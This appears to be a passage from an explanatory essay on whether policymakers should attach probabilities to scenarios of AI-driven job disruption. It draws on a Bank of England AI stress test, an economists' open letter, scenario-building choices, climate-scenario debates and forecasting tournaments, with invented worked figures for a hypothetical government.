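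The Bank's one firm decision in November was to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of whether financial firms can keep operating through cyber attacks and breakdowns, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how the authorities would coordinate if several attacks happened at once. The concern, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), is that AI agents have become more sophisticated and recent incidents have shown how hard they are to control.

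So the scenarios have mostly led to more testing, and the firmest result concerns hacking, not jobs. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, defended this approach in September, writing that understanding, testing and finding "credible points of intervention" must come before regulation, as The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports. Central banks also have limited powers. They can require a bank to hold more capital, but only a parliament and a finance ministry could create the wage insurance in the example.

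Stress tests make good use of scenarios without probabilities. The regulator needs to know whether a bank would survive the scenario, and can order it to strengthen its finances if it would not. But the regulator still has to decide how bad the scenario should be. The Bank bases its private-markets exercise on a shock that is "severe but plausible", and calling a shock plausible means judging its probability, even if no number is given.

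### The economists' letter

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

The statement has four sentences, none of which contains a probability. The signatories write that AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next ten years, that this "could" transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did, and that it "could" bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). In the last sentence, they call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of powerful AI and build institutions to steer it (MIT Stone Center,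 *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

This wording let people with very different expectations sign. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The letter's signatories include Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who had both criticised CitriniResearch's memo. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, Axios reports.

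People who put the chance of mass unemployment at 3% and people who put it at 30% can both sensibly support research and preparation, because this work costs little compared with the possible losses. Korinek's argument for acting quickly doesn't depend on an exact probability either. He says that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" and that societies had decades to adapt to earlier technologies but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

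But the letter names no policy, so nobody can calculate a break-even probability for it. The signatories would probably disagree again if asked to choose between the $10 billion scheme and the $120 billion programme. Their agreement is evidence that economists take the possibility of mass unemployment seriously, but not that it is likely, so a journalist who reported the letter as a forecast would be misusing it.

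### Choosing scenarios means judging probabilities

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the scenarios. The government in the example considered three kinds of disruption from AI, but not a world where AI makes every worker so productive that firms compete to hire them, or one where a solar storm destroys most computers. If it left these out because they seemed too unlikely, it implicitly used probabilities.

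CFG's researchers described their choices in unusual detail, so readers can see where this happens. They started with 25 developments that might matter and narrowed them to nine, such as AI becoming able to speed up AI research threefold. Each development either happens or does not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers then discarded combinations they considered "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant" and grouped the rest into a handful of scenarios.

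Ruling out a single pair of settings removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512. The researchers ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. This may be right, but it is a forecast about two governments. They also dropped the pair in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because they thought the pair unlikely. A reader who saw only the finished scenarios could easily conclude that freely available models always lead to large-scale misuse.

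The treatment of jobs matters most for the government in the example. An AI-caused rise in US unemployment of at least five percentage points was on the list of 25, but the researchers left it out of the final nine because they thought it depended largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Yet in Anthropic's model, the same AI can lead to very low or very high unemployment, depending on how fast wages adjust. A minister using scenarios built on the nine developments would not see that range of outcomes.

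CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios for testing policies, but it also concludes, as one of its main findings, that scenarios without disruption "are unlikely". One of the five is a plateau, in which AI progress stalls, and readers have to guess how much less attention to give it.

Scenarios are still useful despite this objection. Deciding that a future is worth considering takes a much rougher judgement than deciding that its probability is 12%, and people who would give it 2% and 30% can both include it. The danger is treating the scenarios as neutral once someone has chosen them. CFG's researchers acknowledge that views of what is plausible vary, and they asked outside experts to look for omissions. They also published their reasons for discarding several combinations, which lets other people challenge the choice.

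### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions during the 21st century and deliberately gave none of them a probability. In its next assessment, the panel combined the scenarios with climate models and projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8 °C by 2100.

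Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in 2001 to presenting climate scenarios without probabilities. Policymakers need to know whether warming of 5.8 °C is about as likely as 3 °C or far less likely, and Schneider argued that if the experts gave no probabilities, people who knew less would supply their own. He preferred explicit subjective estimates from the people who had built the scenarios.

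Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped lead that work, refused in a reply to *Nature* two months later. They argued that probability in the natural sciences comes from repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat the 21st century. Emissions also depend on choices that people have yet to make, some of which the scenarios might influence. They feared that if experts invented probabilities, the numbers would hide the uncertainty.

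Users did what Schneider had predicted. In the same month as the reply, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a calculation in *Science* that treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. It gave a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9 °C from 1990 to 2100. This calculation also relies on the principle of indifference, so its result depends on how many scenarios of each kind the original team happened to write.

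Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and public policy, argued more broadly in *Climatic Change* in 2008 that detailed storylines make people overconfident, partly through the conjunction fallacy. A vivid account of one route to high emissions also makes it harder to think of other routes to the same result. Readers of four stories may therefore end up with too narrow an idea of what could happen, although the stories were meant to widen it. Morgan and Keith recommended starting from a particular decision and estimating probabilities for the quantities that matter to it.

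The most serious misunderstanding came with a later set of four pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would produce in 2100. It was the only one of the four with no target for limiting climate change, and many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new policies. In *Nature* in 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading. RCP8.5 assumed that coal use would grow about fivefold by the end of the century. It led to nearly 5 °C of warming, while policies already in place were expected to lead to about 3 °C.

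Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later in 2020, replying that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had closely matched the pathway and that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Warming could also exceed expectations if thawing ground and burning forests release more carbon than models assume. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said in its 2021 report that the likelihood of such high emissions is considered low, given recent developments in energy. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues are designing the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, and their highest pathway has lower emissions than RCP8.5.

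A government could make the same mistake with AI. If ministers treated the extreme scenario in the example as business as usual, they would choose the permanent programme, because it costs $220 billion in that scenario and wage insurance costs $310 billion. But if the extreme scenario has a 10% probability and disruption is otherwise mild, wage insurance costs $40 billion on average and the programme costs $130 billion. The extreme scenario is still suitable for testing whether the insurance fund could survive a disaster.

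The climate record supports Schneider's main point, since withholding probabilities did not stop people from using them. But it does not show that experts in 2001 could have estimated those probabilities well. Solar power has become cheap much faster than most of these experts expected, so a precise estimate of future coal use might have been badly wrong. A verbal ranking would still have prevented much of the confusion. The 2021 statement gives no number, but it makes clear that RCP8.5 should not be used as the expected future.

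### Joining scenarios to forecasts

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with short-term forecasts. Scenarios help people imagine distant futures, but they can't be scored for accuracy. Short-term forecasts can, although each covers only a small question. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend writing several scenarios, identifying early developments that would distinguish them, and asking skilled forecasters about a cluster of these developments. As the forecasts change, policymakers can see which scenario the world seems to be approaching.

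Suppose the government asks whether more than 40% of US firms will be using AI by the end of 2027. The figures below are again invented.

| | Probability now | Chance of "yes" in this scenario | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 10% | 29% | 83% |
| Substantial | 25% | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| Extreme | 5% | 90% | 19% | 1% |

The expected loss is now 0.25 × 100 + 0.05 × 500 = $50 billion, so wage insurance is worth having. A "yes" would raise it to about $146 billion, but the permanent programme is better only above $275 billion, so the government should keep wage insurance. The question is useful because a "no" would change the decision, by lowering the expected loss to about $20 billion, below the $25 billion needed to justify any scheme.

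The forecasters' answer is informative even before 2027 ends. The probabilities in the table imply a 24% chance of "yes" (0.7 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.05 × 90%). If good forecasters instead say 60%, the government can accept their forecast only by lowering its 70% probability of mild disruption or revising its view of what happens in each scenario. If it keeps that view, the probability of mild disruption can be at most 37.5%, even with all the remaining probability on the extreme scenario.

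That view is still a judgement with no track record behind it. Forecasters might predict very well how much firms will use AI while everyone remains wrong about whether heavy use leads to unemployment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term estimates to trust.

Several organisations have tried the proposal or something close to it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started a public forecasting site, Foretell, in 2020, and broke broad scenarios about technology and security into questions that people could score. The project later moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and then to RAND. The British government has run Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for officials, since 2020. These projects show that analysts can turn scenarios into questions and find people to answer them,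 but there is little public evidence so far that the answers have changed a government's decision.
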